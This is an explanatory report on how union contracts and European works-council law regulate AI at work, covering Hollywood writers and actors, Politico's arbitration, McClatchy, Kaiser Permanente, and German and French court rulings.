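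- AI is not a writer, so nothing it writes counts as "literary material," the contract's term for the work that earns writers pay and credit.
- A studio that gives a writer unpublished AI text to work from must disclose where it came from. The text cannot reduce the writer's pay or credit, or the rights that writers keep in original stories.
- A studio may not make a writer use a program such as ChatGPT to write. It may require software that checks for plagiarism.
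- A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's consent and must follow its policies.
- Each studio must meet the union at least twice a year, if asked, to discuss how it uses AI and plans to use it.

The writers demanded a ban on training AI on their scripts but did not get one, which was their biggest failure on AI. The writers and studios left the issue unresolved, and each side reserved its legal rights. The WGA may still argue that training AI on certain scripts infringes rights that their writers kept.

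The contract includes worked examples of the pay rule. Suppose a studio has software generate a thriller and hires a writer to fix it. The fees here are invented, but the categories come from the contract. The minimum is $40,000 for a rewrite and $100,000 for a full screenplay, plus $15,000 when the writer starts with no assigned material.

| | If the AI draft counted as a script | Under Article 72 |
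|---|---|---|
| First writer | $40,000 | $115,000 |
| Second writer, hired to revise the first writer's version | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $80,000 | $155,000 |

The studio can still use the AI draft, but not to turn a $115,000 job into a $40,000 one. The studio might save some time with the draft, or it might decide the draft isn't worth the trouble of disclosing.

The studio still makes many other decisions. It can generate a hundred outlines before it hires anyone, or use AI to help decide which scripts to buy. Article 72 doesn't forbid it to film an AI script with no writer. Copyright is probably a stronger deterrent, since American law protects only work with a human author, so a rival could copy the AI-written parts. A separate rule in the 2023 contract sets a minimum number of writers for many television series, and it does more than Article 72 to protect the number of jobs.

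The disclosure rule in Article 72 also serves writers rather than the public, because a studio has to tell the writer that a draft was written by AI but does not have to tell the audience.

### Replicas and synthetic performers

The actors' 2023 contract requires a studio to get an actor's consent before making or using a digital replica, with some exceptions. If the studio makes the replica as part of the actor's employment, it generally owes the actor pay for the replica's work. The studio must tell the actor what the replica will do, so a general waiver is not enough.

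The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes several important exceptions. A studio could alter a performance digitally without new consent if the result stayed within what the actor had "scripted, performed and/or recorded." It could also use a replica to dub an actor into another language without asking. It needed consent to use a replica that somebody else had made, but the contract set no minimum fee for that use.

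The contract was weakest on synthetic performers, characters that look like real people but are not copies of any identifiable person. A studio that wanted to cast one had to notify the union and bargain over whether to pay anything for doing so. In a December note, DLA Piper (2023) said the deal did not address a key area, the studios' ability to create synthetic performers.

Some members thought the union had conceded too much. Justine Bateman, a filmmaker and former actor who had advised the union on AI, objected that any clause on synthetic performers would make it acceptable to cast them in place of people. World Socialist Web Site (2023), a partisan outlet that opposed the deal, argued that the contract made it possible to replace actors with replicas, and complained that voting had begun before members could read the full text. Members approved the contract by 78.33 percent to 21.67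 percent on a turnout of 38.15 percent, according to SAG-AFTRA (2023).

### Video games: another eleven months

Video game performers work under a different contract, which covered about 2,500 people doing voice, stunt and motion-capture work. Their dispute over AI lasted much longer. They went on strike on July 26, 2024, against the game-production arms of companies including Activision, Electronic Arts and Disney, and the union suspended the strike on June 11, 2025.

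The two sides had agreed on most other issues but still disagreed about whom the AI rules would cover. Unlike voice actors, stunt performers whose movements are used to animate monsters usually can't be recognized. The union said the companies' offer would have left many of these performers unprotected by treating their movements as data.

The video game strike was less disruptive than the film strike. It exempted many games already in production, and producers of more than 160 games signed interim agreements accepting the union's AI terms. Those agreements kept some members working and showed that a studio could make games under those terms, but they also made it easier for performers and their employers to wait.

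During the strike, Epic Games put an AI version of Darth Vader's voice into *Fortnite* with the consent of the estate of James Earl Jones, who had voiced the character. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, alleging that an Epic subsidiary had replaced union work without bargaining. An actor's consent protects that actor's likeness, but not the work of other performers who might have been paid to imitate Vader.

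Members ratified the settlement in July 2025 with about 95 percent in favor. It requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas, and lets performers suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. It also raised pay by just over 15 percent immediately, with three further raises of 3 percent each. The right to suspend consent may be the most valuable of these terms. Without it, a company could replace striking actors with their own digital replicas and keep releasing new dialogue in their voices.

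The union also won AI terms without striking. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the union's board approved a deal on commercials in April 2025 that requires 48 hours' notice before a session to create or use a replica, or less if the advertiser books the performer within 48 hours of the session.

### The contracts of 2026

Film and television writers and actors both settled in 2026 without a strike. The writers settled in less than a month. *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (Ulaby, 2026) quotes the union's statement, which puts its health plan first.

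The actors negotiated from February 9 to March 15 and again from April 27 to May 2. On the final day, AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026) announced the agreement but withheld its terms until the union's board had seen them.

Neither union gave up an AI clause from 2023, and the actors gained much more than the writers:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts given to writers | Disclosure, and full pay as the first writer | No change |
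| Licensing work to AI developers | No specific duty to tell the unions | Notice of some paid licenses, and a meeting on request |
| Replicas made from ordinary footage, with no scan | Coverage open to dispute | Covered |
| Replicas that the studio did not make | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | Consent, at least a day's minimum pay, and residuals where an actor would earn them |
| Dubbing with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for films and shows that start shooting from July 2027 |
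| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Also a test of added value, a strict timetable and open-ended damages |

The actors also closed the loophole about what counts as "scripted." The term now covers only a script that the performer received by the last day of shooting the scene. Studios may not use a replica during a strike if its use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Video-game performers had won a similar rule a year earlier.

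The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) adds only one new AI term for writers, which requires a studio to notify the union when it licenses scripts for AI training. The requirement applies only if the buyer is an unaffiliated company that pays the studio, and the AI system is commercially available to the public and intended to create new material. The union can then ask for a meeting about the license, "including remuneration, if any." The actors got nearly the same wording for their performances.

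These conditions exclude a lot. In 2024 the studio Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a custom model on Lionsgate's film and television library, for the studio's own use. A similar deal today would probably not require notice, because the model would not be available to the public. Even when the clause applies, the union can't veto the license or insist on a share of the money. Writers Guild of America West's *Know Your Rights* tells members that the notice includes "any remuneration for writers," which makes the clause sound stronger than it is. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* more accurately says that licensing will be "slightly more onerous."

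Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three, until May 2030 for writers and June 2030 for actors. The studios asked for the extra year, citing stability, and SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the union agreed only after the studios made it worthwhile. The longer term may still hurt the unions, because AI video improved enormously during the last three-year contract and they must now wait until 2030 for their next scheduled chance to strike over it.

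The actors approved their contract with 91.42 percent of the vote, but only about 19 percent of eligible members voted, as Dalton (2026) reports in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*. The share of eligible members who voted no fell from around 8 percent in 2023 to less than 2 percent in 2026, so organized opposition had shrunk, though interest in the vote had also declined. Feedbagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections* describes a group of actors who regard anything short of a ban on synthetic performers as a failure.

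In October, SAG-AFTRA members also ratified four-year contracts for television animation (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) lists stronger AI terms among the gains.

### Tilly Norwood and the price of a synthetic actor

Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character made by the London studio Particle6, has become the focus of the argument over synthetic performers. Before the 2026 talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax," under which a producer who cast a synthetic performer would pay the union what a human would have earned. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the tax was a nonstarter because the studios' use of such performers was still hypothetical.

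Instead, the studios declared that they did not intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value" to the production. They have to show that value compared with both a real actor in person and a digital replica of that actor. If a stunt is too dangerous to film, for example, the union can ask why the studio doesn't pay an actor for the use of a replica. The contract does not define "significant additional value," so an arbitrator may have to decide what it means.

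The damages clause can give studios a financial reason to follow the test. Suppose a role would pay $50,000 and the union has an even chance of winning its case. If an arbitrator could award only the missed pay, breaking the rule would save the studio $50,000 and cost it $25,000 on average. Total damages would have to exceed $100,000 before the studio expected to lose money. The 2026 contract lets the union seek more than the missed pay, but doesn't guarantee that an arbitrator will award it.

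Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that bargaining and arbitration would take about a month, which a producer would have to build into the shooting schedule. He thinks uncertainty about the outcome will itself deter companies from using synthetic performers. That seems plausible for one role in an expensive film, but less so for a studio that wants to use them often, since a single favorable ruling would make the next case much more predictable.

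A studio could also avoid these particular limits by generating a human-looking character on screen and hiring an actor just for the voice, because under the definition a character counts as a synthetic only if no natural person voices it.

In July 2026 Particle6 announced that the AI actor Tilly Norwood would star in a feature film called *Misaligned*. *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy* (Pierrepont, 2026) reports that SAG-AFTRA called Norwood "not an actor" and reminded producers who had signed the union's contract that they must give notice and bargain. Producers who have not signed have no such duty to the union. Particle6's founder, Eline van der Velden, presents the film as proof that AI has a place in high-quality filmmaking and is more than a cheap replacement for people. Pierrepont also describes the financial appeal to producers, who would save on salaries, travel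 and insurance.

### Enforcing the rules

Both unions can take a studio to grievance arbitration, but they first have to learn that it broke a rule. A writer who receives an AI-generated draft may not recognize it as one if the studio doesn't disclose it. The WGA asks members to report any AI they encounter at work, and it kept its legal right to request information from the studios.

These rules have led to few public disputes. The Writers Guild of America West's record of its actions on AI, updated on November 13, 2026, lists letters, proposed laws and court briefs but no arbitration against a studio. By contrast, the journalists' union at Politico has already taken an AI clause to arbitration. Studios may be obeying the rules, or breaking them without anyone noticing. They may also have had little reason to give writers AI drafts once they had to pay full price for the rewrite.

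The unions have fought harder over training, where their contracts protect them least. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven studios and streaming companies, urging them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney the following June, and Warner Bros. Discovery did so in September, to protect the studios' own copyrights. Writers and studios are on the same side in those cases, but they could disagree over who gets the money from a settlement or a license.

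In October 2026 the writers' and actors' unions joined other entertainment unions in a brief supporting *The New York Times* in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. That month the WGA's eastern branch began offering members free software called Cloak, which scrambles a script so that most AI models cannot read it but people can, according to Phillips's *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company*. Cloak may protect a script that a writer emails to an agent or a producer, but it will not help once a studio owns the script and has a clean copy to license.

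## Newsrooms and hospitals: AI clauses put to the test

In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico, a Washington news outlet, had broken its union contract by launching two AI products without notifying the union. Hollywood's AI clauses had led to no such public ruling. Politico's products had made mistakes that reached readers, so the case tested whether a labor contract can protect the public as well as the staff. Health workers at Kaiser Permanente, where a faulty tool could harm patients, have also negotiated a say over AI. Their agreement covers far more people than Politico's but gives them much less power to delay the employer's use of AI.

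### Politico's two AI products

The NewsGuild's branch at Politico and its sister site E&E News represented more than 270 journalists in 2025. Its first contract, which members ratified in 2024, has two main rules on AI. Management must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces a tool that could lead to layoffs or that would "materially and substantively impact" job duties, as the branch's chair put it in The A.V. Club's *Politico staff gear up for legal battle with management over AI*. AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight." While the notice rule mainly protects jobs, the ethics rule also protects readers, because it lets the union enforce standards that had previously been up to management.

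The first product, Live Summaries, used AI to cover the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and later the vice presidential debate. Politico posted the summaries near the top of its homepage without a human editor. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants," which the newsroom's stylebook bars, and misattributed political actions, according to The NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). The union said Politico quietly removed the errors without following its usual corrections process.

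The second product, Report-Builder, went live in March 2025. Politico developed it with the company Capitol AI to let subscribers generate policy reports from Politico's journalism. *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) describes a report that treated *Roe v. Wade* as still in force, although the Supreme Court had overturned the abortion ruling in 2022. Staff also asked the tool what an invented "Basket Weavers Guild" was lobbying for, and it replied that the guild was worried about data privacy. The answer showed that the tool could make something up when it had nothing to report. Politico said Report-Builder was still in testing, and its product team fixed some of the errors, including the one about *Roe*.

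At the hearing in July 2025, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, conceded that he would not publish some of the faulty reports as articles, but argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply to them. He said the tool sat "outside the newsroom" because engineers and product staff had built it and journalists didn't review what it wrote (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). If the arbitrator had accepted this argument, any publisher could have avoided a rule requiring human oversight by not having journalists review the AI's output.

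The arbitrator sided with the union on both products. According to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had not given the required notice or a chance to bargain, and had published AI text without editorial review. He also wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, could not yet match human accuracy and reliability. That finding may not help unions for long, because AI models have improved much since 2024. The duty to give notice will help them for longer because it applies however accurate the tool is.

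### What Politico lost

The ruling did not settle the remedy, so the union and the company negotiated for several more months. In spring 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and never to bring back Live Summaries. The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* mentions no fine and no payment to the journalists.

Politico therefore lost the two products, along with whatever it had spent on them and on fighting the case, and got some embarrassing publicity. But the union had filed its first grievance in August 2024, and by the time the company gave in, Report-Builder had been running for more than a year. The convention coverage was over long before anyone could rule on it.

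Under the East Coast dockworkers' contract, by contrast, employers pay $10,000 a day for breaking its technology rules. At that rate, a year of Report-Builder would have cost Politico $3.65 million. Without such a penalty, a publisher might reasonably decide to launch first and see whether the union wins. That makes much more sense for a short-lived feature than for a product the publisher hopes to sell for years.

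Politico could easily have followed the notice rule, which protected jobs. If managers had told the union about Report-Builder in January 2025, they could have completed the 60 days by March. The human oversight rule, which protected readers, was probably a greater threat to the product, because subscribers wanted reports instantly and an editor would have needed time to check each one.

After the ruling, Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief said they respected the decision and would honor the contract. They also told staff that the media landscape was shifting and that "we must adapt quickly." Ponsford (2025) reproduces their statement in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*.

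### McClatchy's article rewriter

McClatchy, which owns about 30 local newspapers, began using a "content scaling agent" in its newsrooms in early 2026. The tool runs on Anthropic's Claude. An editor enters the web address of a published article and chooses up to five target audiences and a length, and the tool drafts a new version. It can also produce a bulleted summary, a video script or an explainer designed to rank well on Google. In April, for example, the Miami Herald published a 212-word summary of its own nearly 1,100-word story about a supermarket chain's weighing scales. Under the tool's instructions, a person must review each draft before publication.

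Reporters objected especially to seeing their names on these versions. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* describes a staff meeting in March at which Kathy Vetter, an executive, said that reporters would have to keep their bylines on AI versions unless their contracts let them remove their names, and that McClatchy would use their work even if they did. Journalists at the Sacramento Bee used their contractual right to keep their names off the AI versions, but this did not stop the paper from publishing those versions.

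In April, unions at the Bee, the Herald and the Kansas City Star filed grievances alleging that McClatchy had broken contract terms requiring advance notice of any "major technological change." Under such a clause, an employer can argue that the change was not major. McClatchy executives had already described the tool as "Grammarly on steroids," comparing it to a common writing aid.

McClatchy was still negotiating contracts at its papers in the Pacific Northwest. It agreed that generative AI would not interview sources or submit public records requests. It refused to ban deepfakes, put an AI ethics policy in the contract or set rules for correcting AI errors, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026). The union also wanted human direction and review of any content "created by Generative AI." McClatchy proposed inserting "substantially" before "created,"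 which would let the company argue that a rewritten article was still substantially the reporter's work and needed no review. Vetter similarly said at the March meeting that the tool was only reformatting what reporters had written.

Journalists at four McClatchy papers in Washington State held a one-day strike on May 26 over what they said were unfair labor practices. Their union represents only 31 people there (West, 2026, *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations*), so the strike probably cost the chain little. McClatchy's AI tool also helped prompt journalists at the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania to unionize. They had no union when the company began putting reporters' names on AI-made stories in February. They started discussing one in April, and the company recognized it voluntarily, according to The NewsGuild.

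None of this protected jobs. On September 10, McClatchy laid off more than 90 NewsGuild members at 17 publications, about 40 percent of its unionized staff (NewsGuild, 2026, *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers*). The Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*). Two months later, executives presented a restructuring plan built around AI.

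It is hard to say how many of these jobs AI eliminated. Paid digital subscriptions had fallen 17 percent in a year and unique visitors 39 percent, according to *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). So the company would probably have cut staff anyway. But giving notice of a new tool does not oblige an employer to keep anyone on.

### New contracts in Seattle and at Reuters

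Some journalists now want the job protection that McClatchy's staff lacked. The Seattle Times has agreed that AI will not interview sources or write stories. Copy editors and photographers were still unprotected, so the newspaper's union picketed in September 2026 for a guarantee that AI would not replace any newsroom job, according to *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections* (Kaste, 2026).

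Reuters journalists authorized a strike in November 2026 after a year of negotiations, and averted it on December 7 with a tentative contract. *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract* (Lindsay, 2026) reports a 12 percent raise over three years and "new guardrails on AI." The phrase could mean anything from a ban on layoffs to a promise to hold meetings. As the Politico case shows, the value of the guardrails will depend on which tools they cover, how much notice managers must give and what happens if they don't give it.

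Tony Winton, who runs the union for Associated Press journalists, compared writing AI clauses to "nailing Jell-O to the wall" in an interview for the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*. A union can agree on terms for one use of AI, but the employer may move on to another before the contract expires.

### Kaiser Permanente's joint task force

Kaiser Permanente runs hospitals and clinics and insures 12.9 million people. In August 2025 it reached an agreement on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its nurses, technicians and other staff. The two sides have run a formal labor-management partnership since 1997. Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed the talks for MIT, and their report, *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026), calls the agreement a landmark. They are not entirely detached, since Kochan had suggested the format of the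 talks and presented a framework that the negotiators drew on, but they write openly about what the agreement lacks.

The agreement relies on two kinds of joint body:

- **A national task force** has five members from labor and five from management, and should include senior executives with experience in technology. It discusses AI projects that affect two or more of Kaiser's regions, advises on training and makes recommendations.
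- **Unit-based teams** bring together staff and managers from the same department. Kaiser already had more than 3,500 of them. They are now supposed to suggest problems that AI might solve, and Kaiser is to improve the database that tracks their ideas.

Neither body can block the use of an AI tool. Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) promises "timely communication" about technology that affects people's work, but sets no minimum notice period. If Kaiser introduces AI to monitor productivity or performance, it must inform the union "per local practice." Disputes over that promise go through the local contract's grievance procedure.

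The negotiators argued longest about when staff should get involved. The unions wanted a role from "inception," when managers are still deciding what problem to solve. Some managers thought staff could realistically join no earlier than the rollout planning, after the product had been chosen. One warned that nobody could define "inception" clearly and that the word would lead to repeated grievances. The final text says employee input "may include" identifying the problem, which leaves the matter open. The unions also asked repeatedly for a list of the AI tools already in use, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible.

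The workers' strong job protection comes from an older agreement that shields them from layoffs when technology changes. This is probably why the negotiators said little about job losses and spent more time on patients and professional judgment.

The AI agreement also survived a dispute over pay. Alliance unions struck for five days in October 2025, and one of them struck for another four weeks early in 2026. Kaiser pulled out of national bargaining and settled with each local union separately, for a raise of 21.5 percent over four years. Both sides still attached the AI terms to every local contract. OFNHP (2026), one of the Alliance's unions, told its members that moving pay and conditions into local contracts made it easier to file grievances over them, but a grievance will not help much with AI terms this vague.

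### Nurses and the sepsis alert

Other nurses have campaigned against hospital AI without such a partnership. In April 2024, members of the California Nurses Association, which does not belong to the Alliance, protested at Kaiser's medical center in San Francisco. Their national union, National Nurses United, surveyed about 2,300 nurses that year. Half said their employers used software to score how sick patients were, and such scores can determine how many nurses a ward gets. About two-thirds of that half said the scores did not match their own assessments. Nurses who distrust the software may have been more likely to respond, so the survey shows that the complaint is common but does not measure how often the software is wrong.

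For one widely used tool, researchers have measured the errors. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021:

| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not | Total |
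|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Model gave no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

Epic's model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and seven out of eight alerts were false. Epic disputed the findings and later overhauled the model, so these figures do not describe current versions. The case still shows that hospitals can widely adopt a tool before anyone outside the company has checked it.

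False alarms also create work. If each one took a nurse ten minutes, the 6,128 in Michigan would have taken about 1,000 hours. A union can bargain over that workload even when the employer refuses to discuss the model's accuracy.

Overruling an alert can be risky for a nurse. In 2023 Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, told *The Wall Street Journal* about a sepsis alert for a patient with leukemia. Beebe was confident the alert was wrong, because leukemia can produce the abnormal blood counts that triggered it. But hospital rules required a blood test unless a doctor agreed to skip it, and Beebe could have been disciplined if she overruled the alert and was wrong, so the patient had the test.

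Suppose Kaiser wanted to introduce a similar alert today. The table follows it through the Alliance agreement.

| Stage | What workers get | How management can go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | Input that "may include" defining the problem | Pick a product before asking staff |
| Telling the union | Information about planned projects in two or more regions | Give short notice, or start in a single region |
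| Discussing it | Half the seats on the task force | Turn down its recommendations |
| Preparing the wards | Local notice and bargaining over the effects on staff | Launch once it has met its duty to bargain |
| Using it on patients | "The ability to intervene, as appropriate" | Write the rules on what is appropriate |
| Reviewing it | A review of how well the agreement works | Keep an inaccurate tool, since no error rate triggers its removal |

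The union's best chance to delay the alert is in local bargaining, where it can demand more staff or training to handle the extra alarms. A clause like Politico's would also give the union 60 days' notice and let an arbitrator rule on whether the tool had enough human oversight.

The unions and managers disagreed about the bedside stage, which matters most to patients. The unions wanted to protect workers' authority to "override" the software. Managers replied that the law already makes licensed clinicians responsible for their decisions. That answer is reasonable for doctors and nurses, at least in principle, but many Alliance members have no license. Beebe's experience also suggests that legal responsibility may not be enough when hospital rules conflict with a clinician's judgment. The negotiators settled on a statement that AI should "complement clinical judgment and professional practice,"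 which Kochan and colleagues do not consider an enforceable safeguard.

### Why employers resist a veto

Some journalists have asked for more than consultation. Columbia Journalism Review reports a 2026 demand that generative AI tools require approval from a newsroom's union as well as its management. Employers have several reasons to refuse.

Kaiser's managers talked most about speed, because they feared that delays would leave the organization behind its competitors and keep useful tools from patients. The objection is serious, since a union with a veto could block an accurate sepsis alert as easily as a bad one. The unions answered that involving workers early saves time, and gave examples of tools that Kaiser had bought without consulting the people who would use them. Each claim could be true of some tools, and the MIT researchers did not measure whether early involvement more often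 causes delays or saves time.

Managers also pointed out that choosing software involves confidential prices and technical knowledge that most union representatives lack. They added, mainly in private, that some existing joint committees produced little of value and that they did not want another.

*The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) reports that Canadian employers have argued that AI is changing too fast, and its effects are too uncertain, to promise protections now. Uncertainty is a fair reason to avoid detailed rules that may soon be out of date, but it does little to justify refusing to notify unions about AI tools, because a union can't find out how a tool affects its members if it doesn't know the tool exists.

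In August 2026, Ontario's hospitals defeated a request by the Ontario Public Service Employees Union to be notified whenever a hospital expected to use AI. The case covered 14,000 employees, including technicians and therapists, at 57 hospitals. Hospital workers in the province cannot legally strike, so when talks fail, an arbitration board writes the disputed terms of the contract.

The three-member board refused. It decided that the contract's existing article on technological change was already broad enough to cover AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). A hospital will now find it harder to claim that AI falls outside the article, but the union still has to show that a particular system counts as a technological change, which is much the same problem that McClatchy's journalists faced. The union can ask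 again soon, because the contract runs from April 2025 to March 2027 and more than two-thirds of that time had passed before the board issued its decision.

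## Works councils in Germany and France: a legal right to be consulted

The law in Germany and France lets employees have a say over AI through an elected works council, whereas Politico's journalists had to win that right in a contract. The council has legal rights to be informed, be consulted or share in decisions at the workplace. If the employer ignores those rights, the council can go to court instead of calling a strike. German works councils may not strike, although unions can.

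### Germany: software that can monitor staff

A German council's strongest right is codetermination, which means the employer cannot act alone. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives councils this right over "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees" (Federal Ministry of Justice English text).

The Federal Labour Court has long held that a device counts as "designed to" monitor if it is merely suitable for monitoring, as Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021) explains. Most workplace software records who did what and when, so the rule covers it even if managers never look at the records. The textile employers' association Südwesttextil accepts in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that AI systems regularly require codetermination in practice.

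A 2021 reform added several rights that mention AI by name:

- The employer must consult the council about plans to use AI in working procedures, early enough for its objections to influence the plans.
- A council that has to assess AI can call in an expert without proving that it needs one, though it must still agree on the details with the employer.
- Guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss need the council's approval even if AI helped to draft them.

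The reform did not add matching rules for federal public employees, who have separate staff councils. Zöllner (2024) notes in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* that some observers have already called on legislators to fill the gap.

### How a conciliation committee settles a deadlock

If the employer and the council cannot agree on a subject that requires codetermination, either can take it to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides agree on an independent chair or the labor court chooses one. The members vote first without the chair. If they tie, they discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote. The result has the same force as an agreement between the two sides. Each side has two weeks to ask a court to overturn it because the committee exceeded its powers. The employer pays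 for the whole procedure.

Suppose a call center wants AI software that scores every agent's calls, and the works council wants no scores for individuals. Each side appoints two members to the committee, and they split 2–2. The chair could then back a compromise in which the company uses the software but sees scores only for whole teams. The employer would have to accept terms it didn't choose, and the council couldn't block the software by refusing to agree. If the council stayed away, the committee would decide without its members.

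The procedure can still be slow if one side goes to court. A Hamburg committee issued a decision in April 2023, and the employer and the council were still litigating over it two years later (Bundesarbeitsgericht, *1 ABR 23/25*).

Terms set this way can last longer than those in an American union contract. Either side can normally end an agreement with three months' notice, but on codetermination subjects the old terms stay in force until the two sides or a committee replace them. An employer therefore can't escape an AI rule by waiting for the agreement to expire.

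### ChatGPT on private accounts

A Hamburg case from January 2024 shows a limit of codetermination. A global medical technology company wanted its staff to try ChatGPT and similar tools. It published guidelines on its intranet and let employees use the tools voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for an injunction to stop the use of AI and remove the guidelines.

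The court refused, so the council neither stopped nor delayed the company's policy. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that the court saw no risk of surveillance because employees used the tool voluntarily and only through a browser. LexBlog reports that the council also had no right of codetermination under the rules on workplace conduct and health protection.

The ruling gives employers a fairly narrow exception to the requirement for the works council's agreement. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) limits the exception to employers that provide no AI infrastructure of their own. A company that bought ChatGPT accounts and could read the logs would probably need the council's agreement. Employees' private accounts are a poor substitute for most companies, because they have little control over the confidential information that employees type into them.

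### France: no deployment before the council's opinion

French works councils have a weaker right than codetermination, but it covers more technology. An employer with at least 50 employees must consult the council before introducing new technology, even if the technology can't monitor anyone. The employer must explain how it responded to the council's opinion but doesn't have to follow it. Consultation may delay a project by one month, or two if the council appoints an expert, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

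If an employer goes ahead without consulting, the council can ask a judge for an urgent order. In January 2024 an insurer told its council that it planned to introduce several AI applications. A copy of the later court order, Clawdey's *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company*, names the insurer as MetLife Europe. The council repeatedly asked to be consulted, but the company replied that it only had to inform the council. According to CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, the council sued in June and the company opened a consultation in September. By November the council was back in court because employees were already using the tools.

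The company called this a pilot phase. In February 2025 a judge in Nanterre ruled that it was the first stage of deployment, because all the employees concerned were using the tools at least in part. The judge suspended the tools until the consultation ended, with a penalty of €1,000 a day for violations, and awarded the council €5,000 in provisional damages, as Semaine sociale Lamy (2025) reports.

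Other French councils soon brought similar cases:

| Ruling | Technology | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, February 2025 | An insurer's AI applications | Suspended | The "pilot" was already a deployment |
| Créteil, July 2025 | Generative AI at two trade publishers | Switched off | AI was new technology likely to affect press workers |
| Paris, September 2025 | France Télévisions' AI platform | Suspended | It could change how all staff worked |
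| Paris, September 2025 | Update to France Télévisions' HR chatbot | Allowed | No new effect on workers |
| Nanterre, January 2026 | Skills software at CS Group | Suspended | Managers would use it in annual reviews |
| Paris, February 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot 365 | Allowed | Optional, and still an experiment |
| Paris Court of Appeal, May 2026 | A media company's editorial AI tools | Suspended | New to the company, even if common elsewhere |

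The two publishers in the Créteil case belonged to Infopro Digital and produced magazines such as *L'Usine Nouvelle*. Their management had argued that generative AI was not a new technology. The judge ordered management to turn off every generative AI tool it had given staff until the consultation ended. SNJ's statement *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative* says the employees' representatives planned to use that time to have an expert examine the tools. CMS's *L'IA suspendue* says the order was the first to rely expressly on the "new technologies" rule.

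At the public broadcaster France Télévisions, about 800 people had used a platform called MedIAGen since spring 2024. It gave them secure access to commercial AI models and let them build assistants for particular tasks. Managers said nobody had to use it. In the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025), the judge wrote that AI can save employees time but can also reduce their autonomy or intensify their work. The judge ordered the broadcaster to suspend the deployment and begin consulting within 15 days. Each order carried a penalty of €1,500 a day for up to six months.

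The broadcaster kept its HR chatbot, Raiponse. It had consulted the council about the first version in 2022. The new version used a large language model to cover more topics. Staff representatives worried that a wrong answer could lead employees to give up their rights. The judge replied that the old version had already been wrong about 15 percent of the time. A French employer can therefore replace the technology behind a tool without a new consultation if the effects on staff stay much the same.

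The CS Group ruling applied the same test in the opposite direction. CS Group, a software company, was replacing a program that two of its business units used to record skills and generate résumés. In its *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre accepted that the old program already used AI and that the new ones did not do substantially more. But the new programs would cover all employees, and managers planned to use the data in annual reviews and to assign people to projects. CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* concludes that judges now care more about a tool's effects than about its technical novelty.

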